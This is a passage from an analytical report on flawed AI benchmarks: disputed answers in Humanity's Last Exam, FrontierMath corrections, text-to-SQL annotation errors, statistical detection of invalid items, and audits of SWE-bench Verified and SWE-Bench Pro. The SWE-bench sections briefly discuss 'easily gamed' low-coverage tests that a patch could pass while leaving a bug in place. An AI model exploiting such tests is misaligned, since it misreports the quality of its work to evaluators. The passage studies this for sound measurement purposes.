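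The makers replied in a revised version of their paper. They had run two audits of 300 questions each, in which experts reviewed the questions and their original authors could answer objections. Between the audits, they removed or revised the kinds of questions that had caused problems. The expert disagreement rate for the public exam was 15.4% in the second audit, and a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions put the rate for those subjects at about 18%. The latter rate would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, a rule that Phan and colleagues say is close to FutureHouse's approach.

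Their case for the lower figure rests on three observations:

- A single reviewer may not know a decisive fact. In several cases one reviewer produced a decades-old paper, or some other key piece of information, that the others had missed.
- Some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, so the literature may not contain the answer.
- Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the options offered, and a reviewer who looks for a perfect answer will object to all of them.

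The first point is good, and any audit by lone reviewers or a search agent should allow for it. The second is harder to accept as a defence. The exam's rules required unambiguous answers that experts in the field accept, and an answer that only its author can confirm doesn't meet that standard. The third applies at most to the 24% of questions that are multiple-choice. Letting authors respond helps because they know their questions best, but they also had prizes and co-authorship to gain from having those questions accepted.

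The two sides are closer than the headline figures suggest. For chemistry and biology, their estimates are roughly 18% and 30%, over slightly different sets of questions, and much of the gap comes from how many experts have to object to an answer before it counts. Even by the makers' own overall figure, a perfect solver would score only about 85% if all the disputed answers were wrong. That limit hardly mattered in early 2025, because the models in the original evaluation scored between 2.7% and 13.4%, but it matters once models score close to it.

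### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI recruited expert mathematicians to write. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number, and the grader compares it with the reference answer. Almost all the problems are secret, which protects them against contamination but means few outsiders can check them. OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to part of the set.

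On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags and promised a full human review. The corrected version came out a month later, and the total had gone up. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) puts it at 42% of problems:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Affected |
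|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical", and the changelog separates them only into problems corrected and problems removed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, an earlier fix corrected a mistake in the statement of one public problem, for which several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as stated. A reader may guess what the author meant in a word problem about cows, but one wrong condition in a research problem usually changes the answer, so a model that correctly solves the problem as written is marked wrong.

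After the correction, all models' scores rose and their ranking stayed similar. Claude Fable 5, the leader at the time, reached 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. If all 147 errors had made the stored answer impossible to reach, a perfect solver would have scored only 58% on the original problems. The true ceiling was probably somewhat higher, since a model may have matched the key despite some of the errors. But models that stalled around 60% would have seemed to be reaching the limit of their mathematical ability when errors in the key were actually limiting their scores.

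This audit also suggests that automatic checking has improved since the attempts on MMLU. In 2024, language models struggled to find errors in an undergraduate exam. Two years later, an AI-assisted review flagged errors in research-level mathematics that expert authors and reviewers had missed, and after human review, more problems turned out to be affected than had been flagged. It helps that a model strong enough to solve a problem can compare its answer with the stored one and look for the reason if they differ.

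### Database queries as reference answers

In text-to-SQL benchmarks, a model translates a plain-English question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The reference answer is also a SQL query, written by a person. The grader usually runs both queries on a stored database and compares the results.

Suppose the question is how many customers ordered something in 2024, but the reference query counts orders, so a customer with three orders is counted three times. A correct query returns 410, the reference returns 655, and the model's correct query is marked wrong. If no customer in the database ordered more than once, both queries return the same number and the mistake goes unnoticed. A wrong query can also pass because it returns the same result as a correct reference on this data.

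Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had experts examine two widely used benchmarks. They found errors in just over half of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and in more than 60% of those they checked in Spider 2.0-Snow. When they corrected part of BIRD's development set and reran 16 open-source systems from its leaderboard, some systems moved by as many as nine places. In contrast, model rankings on FrontierMath, like those on ImageNet, stayed roughly the same despite the benchmark's many errors.

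### Finding suspects from the pattern of responses

To build the platinum benchmarks, people had to read every question that any model failed, which on a large and difficult exam would be most of the questions. Truong and colleagues rank the questions first, using only a table of which models got which questions right.

They start from the habit of reporting a model's mean score. Suppose the mean score captures everything that the responses reveal about a model's ability. Two models that both score 70% are then equally able, no matter which questions each got right. Suppose also that, for a model of given ability, success on one question doesn't affect success on another. Truong and colleagues show that the questions must then all measure a single ability, and that the chance of a correct response follows a formula known as the Rasch model:

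P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

Here θ is the model's ability and z the difficulty of the question. For a question of difficulty 0, a model with ability 1 has a 73% chance and a model with ability −1 a 27% chance. More ability means a better chance on every question, so across many models, success on one question should go together with success on any other. Three statistics measure whether it does:

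- **Average tetrachoric correlation.** This treats each right or wrong response as the visible side of a hidden continuous quantity that either reaches a threshold or doesn't. It estimates how strongly the hidden quantities of two questions are correlated, and then averages the result over all the other questions.
- **Item scalability.** This adds up a question's covariances with all the other questions and divides the sum by the amount of variation expected from chance.
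- **Item-total correlation.** This is the ordinary correlation between the results on one question and the models' total scores.

Under the Rasch model, none of the three statistics should be negative. Suppose the answer key repeats the earlier mistake of giving the median as 4 instead of 3.5. Five strong models answer 3.5 and fail, while five weak ones make the same mistake as the key and pass. Because failure now goes with high ability, all three statistics turn negative and the question moves to the top of the list for review.

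Truong and colleagues applied this method to nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models on each. They took the 50 questions with the most suspicious tetrachoric correlations from each benchmark and gave most of them to specialists, including two licensed medical professionals for the medical exams and a native speaker for a Thai one. A question counted as invalid if it was ambiguous, its answer key was wrong, or the grader rejected correct responses because of their format. On the benchmark where the method did best, reviewers confirmed that 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%) were invalid. This figure doesn't measure how many invalid questions the method missed.

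For GSM8K, Truong and colleagues could estimate how many invalid questions their statistics missed, because the platinum annotations had already identified 88. The statistics found these faster than simpler methods did, but each one missed some that another caught. The expert also found 16 invalid questions that the earlier revision had overlooked, partly because Truong and colleagues defined "invalid" more widely. For example, one problem about popsicles and ice cream has the answer 7, and the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

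Such format problems were very common. Truong and colleagues had a language model review the first 100 GSM8K questions, and people then checked its verdicts. About 30 questions were invalid, of which 28 had a grading problem, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong key. The ambiguous and wrongly keyed questions made up only 2% of the sample, well below the 9% in the platinum annotations. Some may have been counted only as grading problems, because each question was assigned a single category, or the reviewers may have been more lenient about wording.

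The method can also flag a valid question. Real exams test more than one skill, and each question draws on those skills to different degrees. Truong and colleagues show that two questions can then be negatively correlated if they draw on very different skills, or if a skill that helps with one hurts on the other. For example, a mathematics exam might have a single problem that contains an irrelevant number as a trap. If the models that calculate best tend to use every number they see, they will fail it, and some weaker models that read more carefully will pass. The problem is valid and arguably more informative than the others, but its statistics resemble those of a question with a wrong key. An auditor who deleted every flagged question without reading it would make the exam more uniform and remove the evidence of the second skill.

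Similar models are also a problem. Human exams have thousands of test takers, while these leaderboards have fewer than 100 models, many with similar training data and designs. Precision on GSM8K rose with the number of models and developers, and Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

Even with a large and varied group of models, the method can't assess a question that every model fails, because the results don't vary and none of the three correlations can be calculated. This happens when the key is wrong and no model matches it, but also when a sound question is too hard for all of them. Exams such as Humanity's Last Exam deliberately collected questions that models failed, so when they were new, the method would have revealed little about many of their worst errors. Its flags become more useful as models improve and their results start to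 differ.

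## The human re-annotation behind SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI had software developers read every task in a large random sample from SWE-bench, whereas auditors of exams had often used models' responses to decide which questions people should read. OpenAI kept only the tasks that none of the developers seriously objected to. That August, OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified, which soon became a standard measure of models' coding ability.

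OpenAI suspected that the original benchmark made models look weaker than they were. It had found three causes of false fails: tests that were too specific or unrelated to the issue, issue texts that left the problem unclear, and environments in which tests failed whatever the model did. The developers' review dealt with the first two. For the third, OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators wrote new grading software that runs each task in a container, a package with the software the task needs. This may not have solved the problem everywhere. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch evaluates models on only the 484 tasks that it could validate on its infrastructure.

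### The annotators and their instructions

OpenAI's engineers first carefully labelled 50 tasks and built an onboarding test from them. The 93 developers who passed the test all had experience with Python and received detailed feedback during training. They had time to get to know the code of the 12 projects that the tasks come from, though they weren't necessarily experts in those projects. They reviewed 1,699 of the benchmark's 2,294 tasks, and three developers reviewed each one separately.

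*SPICE* (Bhatia, Oliva and colleagues, 2025), a paper on automating this kind of review, estimates that the campaign took about 2,265 hours, at 20 minutes per review. That figure includes a fourth person on each task to settle disagreements, whom OpenAI's account doesn't mention. With only three reviews per task, the total would be about 1,700 hours.

The published rubric, OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, has two main questions. For the first, annotators imagined an experienced engineer who has the issue text and the code but can't ask anyone for clarification. For the second, they compared the reference solution and its tests with the issue text. They looked especially for function names, variable names or error messages that the tests require and the text doesn't mention. Both questions use a scale from 0 to 3:

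| Label | Is the issue text clear enough? | Would all reasonable solutions pass the tests? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution requires | Yes, every possible solution | keep |
| 1 | There are gaps, but also a sensible interpretation | Most would, but some unusual ones may not | keep |
| 2 | It is vague, and success is hard to define | Some perfectly reasonable ones may not | remove |
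| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand without more information | The tests are too narrow, too broad or about something else | remove |

Annotators had to justify each label in at least 100 characters. They also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for the fix, said whether the task had any other major problem, and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5.

For each question, OpenAI used the highest of the three labels. A task whose tests were labeled 0, 0 and 2 therefore counted as a 2 and was removed. OpenAI also removed a task if any annotator answered "yes" to the question about other major problems. It chose this rule because annotators can easily overlook a problem and some problems are open to interpretation. It accepted that the rule would discard some sound tasks.

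### A test that demands an exact warning

The rubric uses the task scikit-learn-14520 as its example of label 2 for the issue text and label 3 for the tests. Scikit-learn is a Python library for machine learning, and its `TfidfVectorizer` tool turns documents into weighted word counts. A user noticed that one of the tool's functions accepts a `copy` setting but ignores it, because the code always uses `copy=False`. In the issue, the user pointed to the relevant lines and ended by asking whether they had missed something.

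It is unclear from the text whether this is a bug. An engineer could make the setting work, remove it or explain in the documentation that it has no effect. The project's developers chose to keep the setting for now and warn anyone who used it. Their test calls the function with `copy=True` and checks for a deprecation warning, a notice that a feature is due to be removed. The warning has to state that `copy` is unused, was deprecated in version 0.22 and will no longer be supported in version 0.24.

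An engineer who makes `copy` work has fixed what the user complained about but fails the test because the code raises no deprecation warning. An engineer who guesses that the developers wanted this warning will still fail unless the wording matches. The developers settled on the wording in the pull request discussion, which the model can't see. The task is therefore underspecified, and its test is overly strict.

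OpenAI also published an example of a good task. The issue gives a short piece of text that crashes a function in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The new check runs the function on the same text and compares the result with the right expression, so any correct repair passes. The published label is 0 for both questions.

### What the annotators removed

Annotators flagged 38.3% of the tasks for problems with their issue text and 61.1% for problems with their tests. Filtering out tasks with these or other major problems removed 68.3% of the sample.

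The two main percentages add up to far more than the 68.3% of tasks that were removed, so at least 31% of all tasks must have had both flags. This overlap is unsurprising, since the rubric treats a test as unfair when it depends on something the issue text leaves out. No more than about 7% of tasks were removed without a flag on their tests, so the test flags alone would have removed most of the tasks that were filtered out.

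About 539 tasks remained. To choose 500 of them, OpenAI first took as many as possible of those estimated to take more than an hour, then drew the rest at random. Only 45 of the 500 (9%) are estimated to take more than an hour, compared with about 377 tasks (22%) in the original sample. If no other longer tasks remained, annotators removed 88% of the longer tasks and about 63% of the shorter ones. Longer tasks may have more flaws, because larger changes involve more decisions that an issue text can fail to mention. Annotators may also have been quicker to object to tasks they found hard to follow.

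### The check by difficulty

GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Both results used Agentless, its best-performing scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work). Vals AI, which runs its own evaluations, now lists Claude Opus 5 at 97–98% on tasks of up to an hour and 90% on those of one to four hours.

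A score can double because a filter removed impossible tasks or because it removed hard ones. Comparing scores among tasks of similar difficulty helps show which happened. Suppose a benchmark has 100 short and 100 long tasks, and half of each are impossible. A model solves 20 of the short tasks and 5 of the long ones.

| | Short tasks solved | Long tasks solved | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
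| Original benchmark | 20 of 100 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 12.5% |
| After removing 80 long tasks at random | 20 of 100 (20%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 17.5% |
| After removing the impossible tasks | 20 of 50 (40%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 25% |

Removing long tasks raises the overall score but leaves the scores within the short and long groups unchanged, whereas removing impossible tasks raises all three. The comparison can distinguish the two effects because, under the rubric, annotators estimated the time for each task as if any ambiguity about the goal had already been resolved. An impossible task with a trivial fix therefore counts as short.

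OpenAI averaged results across several scaffolds and found that scores within the difficulty groups were higher on SWE-bench Verified than on the original benchmark, most clearly in the two easiest groups, which have the most tasks. Scores within the groups had stayed about the same on SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset deliberately made easier. This is good evidence that the annotators removed many tasks no model could have passed.

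It doesn't show that they removed nothing else. The groups are broad, and tasks within one can differ a lot in difficulty. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, cite timings by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, for four tasks labelled as taking less than 15 minutes. Engineers needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are very few, and the engineers may have known the code less well than the rubric assumes. But if the estimates are that rough, the filter could have raised the scores by removing the harder tasks within each group. The filter also favoured clearly written issues, which are easier to solve than vague ones that an engineer could still work out, even if both need the same fix.

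The two GPT-4o scores also allow a rough estimate of how many removed tasks were possible. The surviving 31.7% of tasks, at a 33.2% success rate, contribute 10.5 percentage points to the original score of 16%. The other 5.5 points must come from the removed tasks, which means GPT-4o passed about 8% of them. This assumes that the 500 tasks represent all the surviving tasks and that the change of grading software made no difference. Some of the passes may have been false, or the model may have remembered the fix from training, but some of the removed tasks were probably sound, as OpenAI expected.

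### The worst of three labels

How well the rule works depends on how often annotators make mistakes. Nobody measured that, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose half of the tasks are flawed, and each annotator wrongly flags 20% of the sound tasks and misses 50% of the flawed ones. Suppose too that the three annotators' mistakes on a task are independent.

The filter keeps a sound task only if none of the three annotators flags it, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. It keeps a flawed task only if all three miss the flaw, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Of 1,000 tasks, half of them flawed, the filter keeps 256 sound ones and about 63 flawed ones, so about 20% of the kept set is flawed.

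| Rule | Sound tasks kept | Flawed tasks kept | Flawed share of the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator decides | 80% | 50% | 38% |
| Majority of three | 90% | 50% | 36% |
| Worst of three | 51% | 12.5% | 20% |

The majority rule hardly improves on a single annotator, because if each person notices a flaw only half the time, at least two out of three will also notice it only half the time. OpenAI's rule does much better because it needs only one annotator to notice the flaw, but it also discards nearly half of the sound tasks. A benchmark with thousands of candidates can accept this loss. With five annotators, the flawed share would fall to 9%, but only a third of the sound tasks would remain.

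In this example, the filter removes 68% of the tasks, almost exactly the share removed in the real campaign. The match doesn't confirm the invented rates, because very different rates would match just as well. If annotators never made mistakes, 68.3% of the original tasks were flawed and none of the kept ones are. If only 20% of the original tasks were flawed, and each annotator wrongly flagged 27% of the sound ones and missed 30% of the flawed ones, the filter would also remove 68.3%, and less than 2% of the kept tasks would be flawed. The 68.3% is the share of tasks that at least one annotator objected to. It is weak evidence of how many tasks in the original SWE-bench were flawed, or how many flawed ones remain in the 500.

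Brand and Denain directly estimated the share of invalid tasks in the benchmark. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved, examined 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. If the same proportion holds for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. If it also holds for tasks that only one or two of the entries solved, the figure is 10%. They judged strictly to get an upper bound. However, their method assumes that tasks most entries solve are sound, and OpenAI's 2026 audit found more flawed tasks than they estimated.

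### When annotators make the same mistakes

The 12.5% figure assumes that annotators miss flaws independently of one another. If half of the flaws are easy to spot, with a 20% chance that an annotator misses them, and half are subtle, with an 80% chance, each annotator still misses half of the flaws on average. But all three miss an easy flaw less than 1% of the time and a subtle one 51% of the time. On average, 26% of the flawed tasks then survive instead of 12.5%, and they make up 34% of the kept set instead of 20%. In the extreme case, all three annotators catch the same half of the flaws and miss the rest. Half of the flawed tasks then survive, about the same as the share of sound tasks that survive, so the filter barely changes the proportion of flawed tasks.

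Several features of the campaign could have led annotators to make the same mistakes:

- The instructions told them to open the pull request and become familiar with it before they judged the issue text. Someone who has just seen the fix may find a vague request clear. In the scikit-learn task, for example, a deprecation warning seems a natural response once you know that the developers chose it.
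- The instructions told them to study the tests, but not to write a second solution and run it. A requirement that only shows up when a different solution fails is easy for all three to overlook.
- They saw the tests that the pull request had added or changed. The question didn't cover the many pass-to-pass tests elsewhere in the project, which can also reject a valid solution.
- They all trained on the same 50 tasks, so any mistake in how OpenAI's engineers had labelled those could have spread to everyone.

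Bhatia and colleagues reduced each published label to "keep" or "remove" and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between annotators on the same scale as Cohen's kappa. Alpha was 0.41 for the tests and 0.24 for the issue text (given as 0.21 elsewhere in the paper). Both are well below the 0.67 or so that researchers usually require.

Together with the percentages of flagged tasks, these values show that replacing the rule with a majority vote would have produced a noticeably different benchmark. For 61.1% of tasks to be flagged for their tests with an alpha of 0.41, the three annotators must have been divided over the tests in 40–44% of all tasks. This means that at least one annotator would have kept the task in about two-thirds of the flagged cases. For the issue text, the same calculation gives at least five in six.

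Some of this disagreement comes from the scale. Tests get a 1 if the solutions they might reject are "unusual" and a 2 if those solutions are "perfectly reasonable", and this distinction determines whether a task is kept. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that this boundary is hard to draw. Seven software engineering researchers, including some of the paper's authors, applied the same rubric to 840 tasks from a similar collection, SWE-Gym, with two people labeling each task. Their weekly alpha ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for the issue text and from about 0 to 0.39 for the tests. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that such judgments are inherently subjective.

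Lack of knowledge probably contributed to the disagreement too. Agreement about the tests was unusually high in the first week, when many tasks came from a project the team had already discussed in depth. It was lowest in the week they worked on SQLGlot, which was unfamiliar to them. Familiarity with the code should not have helped this much if the disagreement were only a matter of taste.

Annotators can share mistakes even when their overall agreement is low. When all three miss a flaw, their labels agree, which raises alpha. If annotators made independent mistakes at the invented error rates from the last section, alpha would be only about 0.1. The real annotators were either more accurate than that or more alike in their mistakes, and their labels alone aren't enough to tell which.

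### Tests that are too easy to pass

OpenAI never directly asked the annotators whether an incorrect solution could pass. The rubric's section on tests, headed "False Negatives", covers valid solutions that the tests might reject, and the rubric has no matching section on false positives. OpenAI's announcement gives "easily gamed" tests as an example of what annotators could report in a free-text field, but in the rubric itself OpenAI asked only whether there were any other major issues and gave no examples. To report the problem, an annotator would have had to think of it unprompted and consider it serious enough to disqualify the task.

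The published example of a good task shows how this gap lets a weak test through. The new check for the SymPy function uses only the piece of text from the issue, so a patch that returned the right expression for that text but left the bug in place for all others would pass. The label of 0 is still correct under the rubric, because the check doesn't reject any valid solution.

The less a test checks, the better it does on the rubric's question. The earlier test that checks only whether the median of 1, 2, 3 is 2 accepts every correct function, so it deserves a 0. The filter may therefore have increased the proportion of weak tests. To use invented numbers again, if a fifth of the original tasks had weak tests, and annotators removed half of these tasks and three-quarters of the others, a third of the remaining tasks would have weak tests.

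Descriptions published over two years have made the review sound broader than it was. According to SWE-bench's website, annotators checked that the tests "are correct", and Bhatia and colleagues call the second question a "test coverage assessment". In software testing, coverage usually means how much of the code or its behaviour the tests check. The annotators judged how many valid solutions the tests would accept, which is almost the opposite concern. Brand and Denain do warn that patches that pass the tests can still be wrong, so scores may be too high.

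When OpenAI later reviewed SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark built in a similar way, it gave reviewers a separate category for low-coverage tests. OpenAI reports that this was the most common label on 9.4% of that benchmark's tasks. The figure doesn't carry over to SWE-bench Verified, which has different tasks, but it shows that experienced engineers do report a noticeable number of weak tests when asked about them.

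## Tests that reject correct solutions

Developers usually write the test for a bug fix after deciding how to fix the bug. In an open-source project, the contributor and the project's maintainers often discuss the fix at length first. The test then checks for the details they settled on, such as a function name, the wording of an error or a return value. OpenAI says such tests are strict because developers wrote them to confirm one specific change. A benchmark uses the same tests to judge solutions by a model that never saw the discussion.

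The annotators for SWE-bench Verified were supposed to remove tests that reject correct solutions. In 2026, OpenAI went back to the 500 tasks they had kept, and later audited the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. It found many overly strict tests and underspecified tasks in both.

### A missing function name and two missing issues

The task pylint-4551 concerns Pyreverse, a tool that draws class diagrams of Python programs. A user complained that Pyreverse ignored Python's optional type hints, which state what type of value a variable should hold. In the user's example, an argument `a` has the hint `str`, and the user wanted the diagram to show something like `a : String`.

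The developer's solution included a new helper function, `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name. If a solution doesn't have a function with that name in the same place, Python raises an error while loading the test file, and none of its tests run. The issue never mentions the helper, so a model could draw every diagram correctly and still fail. OpenAI accepts that some models might think to create it, but reports that many valid solutions fail on the import. The task passed both a filter that SWE-bench's creators used to catch errors caused by missing names and a later review by three annotators.

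The tests for sympy-18199 cover more work than the task describes. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers *x* whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. The function missed the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. In the issue's example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, the answer should include 0 because 17 × 17 and 0 to the fifth power are both divisible by 17.

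The pull request fixed two other issues with the same function. Its release note lists support for composite moduli (values of *p* that aren't prime). The task text includes only the issue about the missing zero, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The first task needs a test that checks the diagram without importing the helper. The second needs either the two missing issues added to its text or the tests for them removed.

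### The audit of 138 hard tasks

Both examples come from OpenAI's February 2026 audit. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any problem they reported.

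| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce an implementation detail | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions the task doesn't describe | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |
| **Any of these** | **59.4%** | **82** |

OpenAI says in its summary that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks have tests that reject correct solutions. Its more detailed account supports a weaker claim, because the 59.4% there covers problems with the tests, the task description or both, and includes seven tasks that fit neither main category. The two main categories account for 75 tasks, or 54% of those audited.

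The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the 138 tasks are a selected hard subset, so the 59.4% should not be applied to the other 362. Tests that reject correct solutions can make a strong model fail, so they will be common among the tasks it fails. If 59.4% of all 500 tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 41%, but the leading models already scored about twice that.

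The share for the whole benchmark could still be higher than 16.4%, because OpenAI didn't review the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Some of those may have overly strict tests whose requirements o3 happened to meet.

The true figure could also be lower, because six reviewers are more likely than three to include someone who objects to a sound task. If each reviewer wrongly objected to 10% of sound tasks, and their mistakes were independent, at least one of the six would object to 47% of them. The result depends heavily on how well the second team rejected mistaken objections, and OpenAI gives no figures for that. A mistaken objection only excluded a usable task when OpenAI was building SWE-bench Verified, but in an audit that estimates how many tasks are flawed, a mistaken objection that survives the second check makes the estimate too high.

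### Other estimates for SWE-bench Verified

Brand and Denain's earlier estimate, 5–10% of the benchmark, is lower partly because they judged only 35% of the hard tasks they examined to be invalid, compared with OpenAI's 59%. They were not lenient, since they counted a task as invalid when its issue said that negative hours caused a failure and its tests also checked negative minutes, though many engineers would fix both without being asked. Epoch AI, which published their report, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

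Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, examined whether the fail-to-pass tests for all 500 tasks in the benchmark would accept every reasonable fix that a competent developer might write from the issue text. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, rated each task from 1 to 4 on this question. Aggarwal and Hu flagged the 117 tasks (23%) that both models rated 3 or 4.

Aggarwal and Hu first tested the two judges on 206 tasks with known labels. The judges flagged 89% of the tasks that earlier human reviews had judged too strict, and 4% of the tasks that annotators had cleared and nearly all leading submissions had solved. Adjusting the 23% for these two error rates hardly changes it. But the labelled tasks were clear cases, so the error rates may not hold for the borderline tasks on which people disagree most.

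OpenAI's selection could have strongly affected its percentage, because the judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions had solved but only 5% of those that at least 90% had solved. They also flagged 58% of the tasks expected to take more than an hour and 13% of those expected to take less than 15 minutes. This supports the suspicion that larger changes involve more decisions that an issue text can leave out.

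Aggarwal and Hu then tried to confirm the flags by running code. They collected 2,186 patches that had failed the fail-to-pass tests on flagged tasks but had broken no pass-to-pass tests. They used a language model to loosen the disputed requirements in the tests, then checked automatically that the unrepaired code still failed and that the reference solution and earlier successful patches still passed. With the looser tests, 61% of the 2,186 patches passed.

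Some of those patches may be wrong, because loosening a test lets more patches pass even if the original test was fair. To measure this, Aggarwal and Hu had the language model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of them, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test rightly covered.

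The original test for the task pylint-4661 is unfair, but loosening it risks accepting wrong solutions. A user filed an issue asking for Pylint to stop storing data in its own folder in the home directory and to follow a common standard, which would put the data in `~/.local/share/pylint`. The original test instead requires the folder for cached files, and none of the top 30 submissions passed it. All 30 passed the loosened test, but that test accepts almost any full path that contains the name Pylint, including `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue gives no reason to use.

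If all the newly passing patches were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu rightly treat these numbers as upper bounds. The experiment is still better evidence than reviewers' opinions alone, because it shows that the details the judges identified had often caused submissions to fail.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a Scale AI benchmark with longer tasks from more recently maintained projects. Scale AI had tried to fill the gaps that issue texts leave. It says human experts turned the material from each code change into a problem statement and a list of requirements, with an optional description of the interface. These additions often specify function names and messages that the tests use.

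The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited these tasks and published the results in July 2026. The audit had three parts:

1. An automatic filter read the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests. It flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken.
2. AI agents investigated the 286 tasks with access to each project's code. They could run the tests and study why earlier attempts had failed. After several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
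3. Five experienced engineers separately reviewed each of the 286 tasks. They formed an opinion from the task text, tests and reference solution before looking at the filter's analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both would miss any flaws in those tasks.

The problems fell into four categories: overly strict tests, underspecified tasks, low-coverage tests and misleading task texts. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading task text from the Open Library project. The task specified one space, but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

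The 74% overlap between the engineers' judgments and the agents' categories refers to the kind of problem, so the two reviews may still have agreed on whether a task was broken in the other 26%. OpenAI also says that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. That is hard to reconcile with the engineers' total of 249 out of 286, unless a task also had to reach some level of severity to count. The engineers rated severity, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it used the ratings.

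The largest disagreement was over low-coverage tests. This was the label engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), while in the agents' review it applied to 4.1% (about 30). If each broken task counts once, under its main problem, excluding these tasks leaves 180 broken tasks in the engineers' review and 170 in the agents' review. Those are 24.6% and 23.3% of the benchmark, a difference of little more than one percentage point.

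The 30% figure includes tasks with low-coverage tests, which let incomplete work pass. The other three problems mainly make correct work fail, so the share of tasks that are unfair to models is several points lower than 30%. The division into categories is only approximate, because engineers gave a task several labels more often than the agents did.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and named no replacement. It called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

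### Scale AI's revision

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) revised the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repairing 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarding 89, or 66% in total. Nine of the eleven authors work at Scale AI, and the paper mentions OpenAI's 30% estimate without disputing it. Scale AI doesn't appear to have published a rebuttal elsewhere.

The 66% isn't comparable with OpenAI's figure, because over half of the affected tasks had problems with the grading software or environment. In 141 tasks (19%), the tests required something that the instructions didn't state, and in another 15 (2%), the instructions contradicted the tests. Together these make up 21% of tasks, close to OpenAI's figures of 23–25% when low-coverage tests are excluded.

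One of the 141 tasks asked for a scan of the applications installed on a Mac. The instructions said to use the name of an application's folder if the program couldn't read the application's name. Two of the four AI setups that Dan and colleagues tried followed this instruction and reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample` because the reference solution removes the `.app` ending. None of the setups solved the original task. After Dan and colleagues revised the task to say that the ending should be removed, all five systems they tested solved it.

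Dan and colleagues kept the hidden tests fixed and changed the instructions. If a test checked behaviour that the reference solution had added, the instructions had to state that behaviour, but not how to program it. They discarded tasks whose tests depended on how the developer had written the code. When an engineer corrected a task during review, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution had to solve the new version. Dan and colleagues kept the correction only if that solution passed.

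Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks. This is strong evidence that these tasks are solvable, but repairs to the grading software and the removal of 89 tasks also raised the score. Some of the added instructions may have been unnecessary. Of the 119 tasks repaired for unstated requirements, 94 came from a final review of the whole benchmark, not from flags that the engineers had confirmed. Most of the repairs were short additions, such as an exact value or the order of a list, and a careful programmer might have worked some out from the existing code.

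### Comparing the estimates

| Benchmark | Source | What counts | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Brand and Denain | invalid task | 5–10% |
| | OpenAI | flawed test or text, among 138 hard tasks | 16% |
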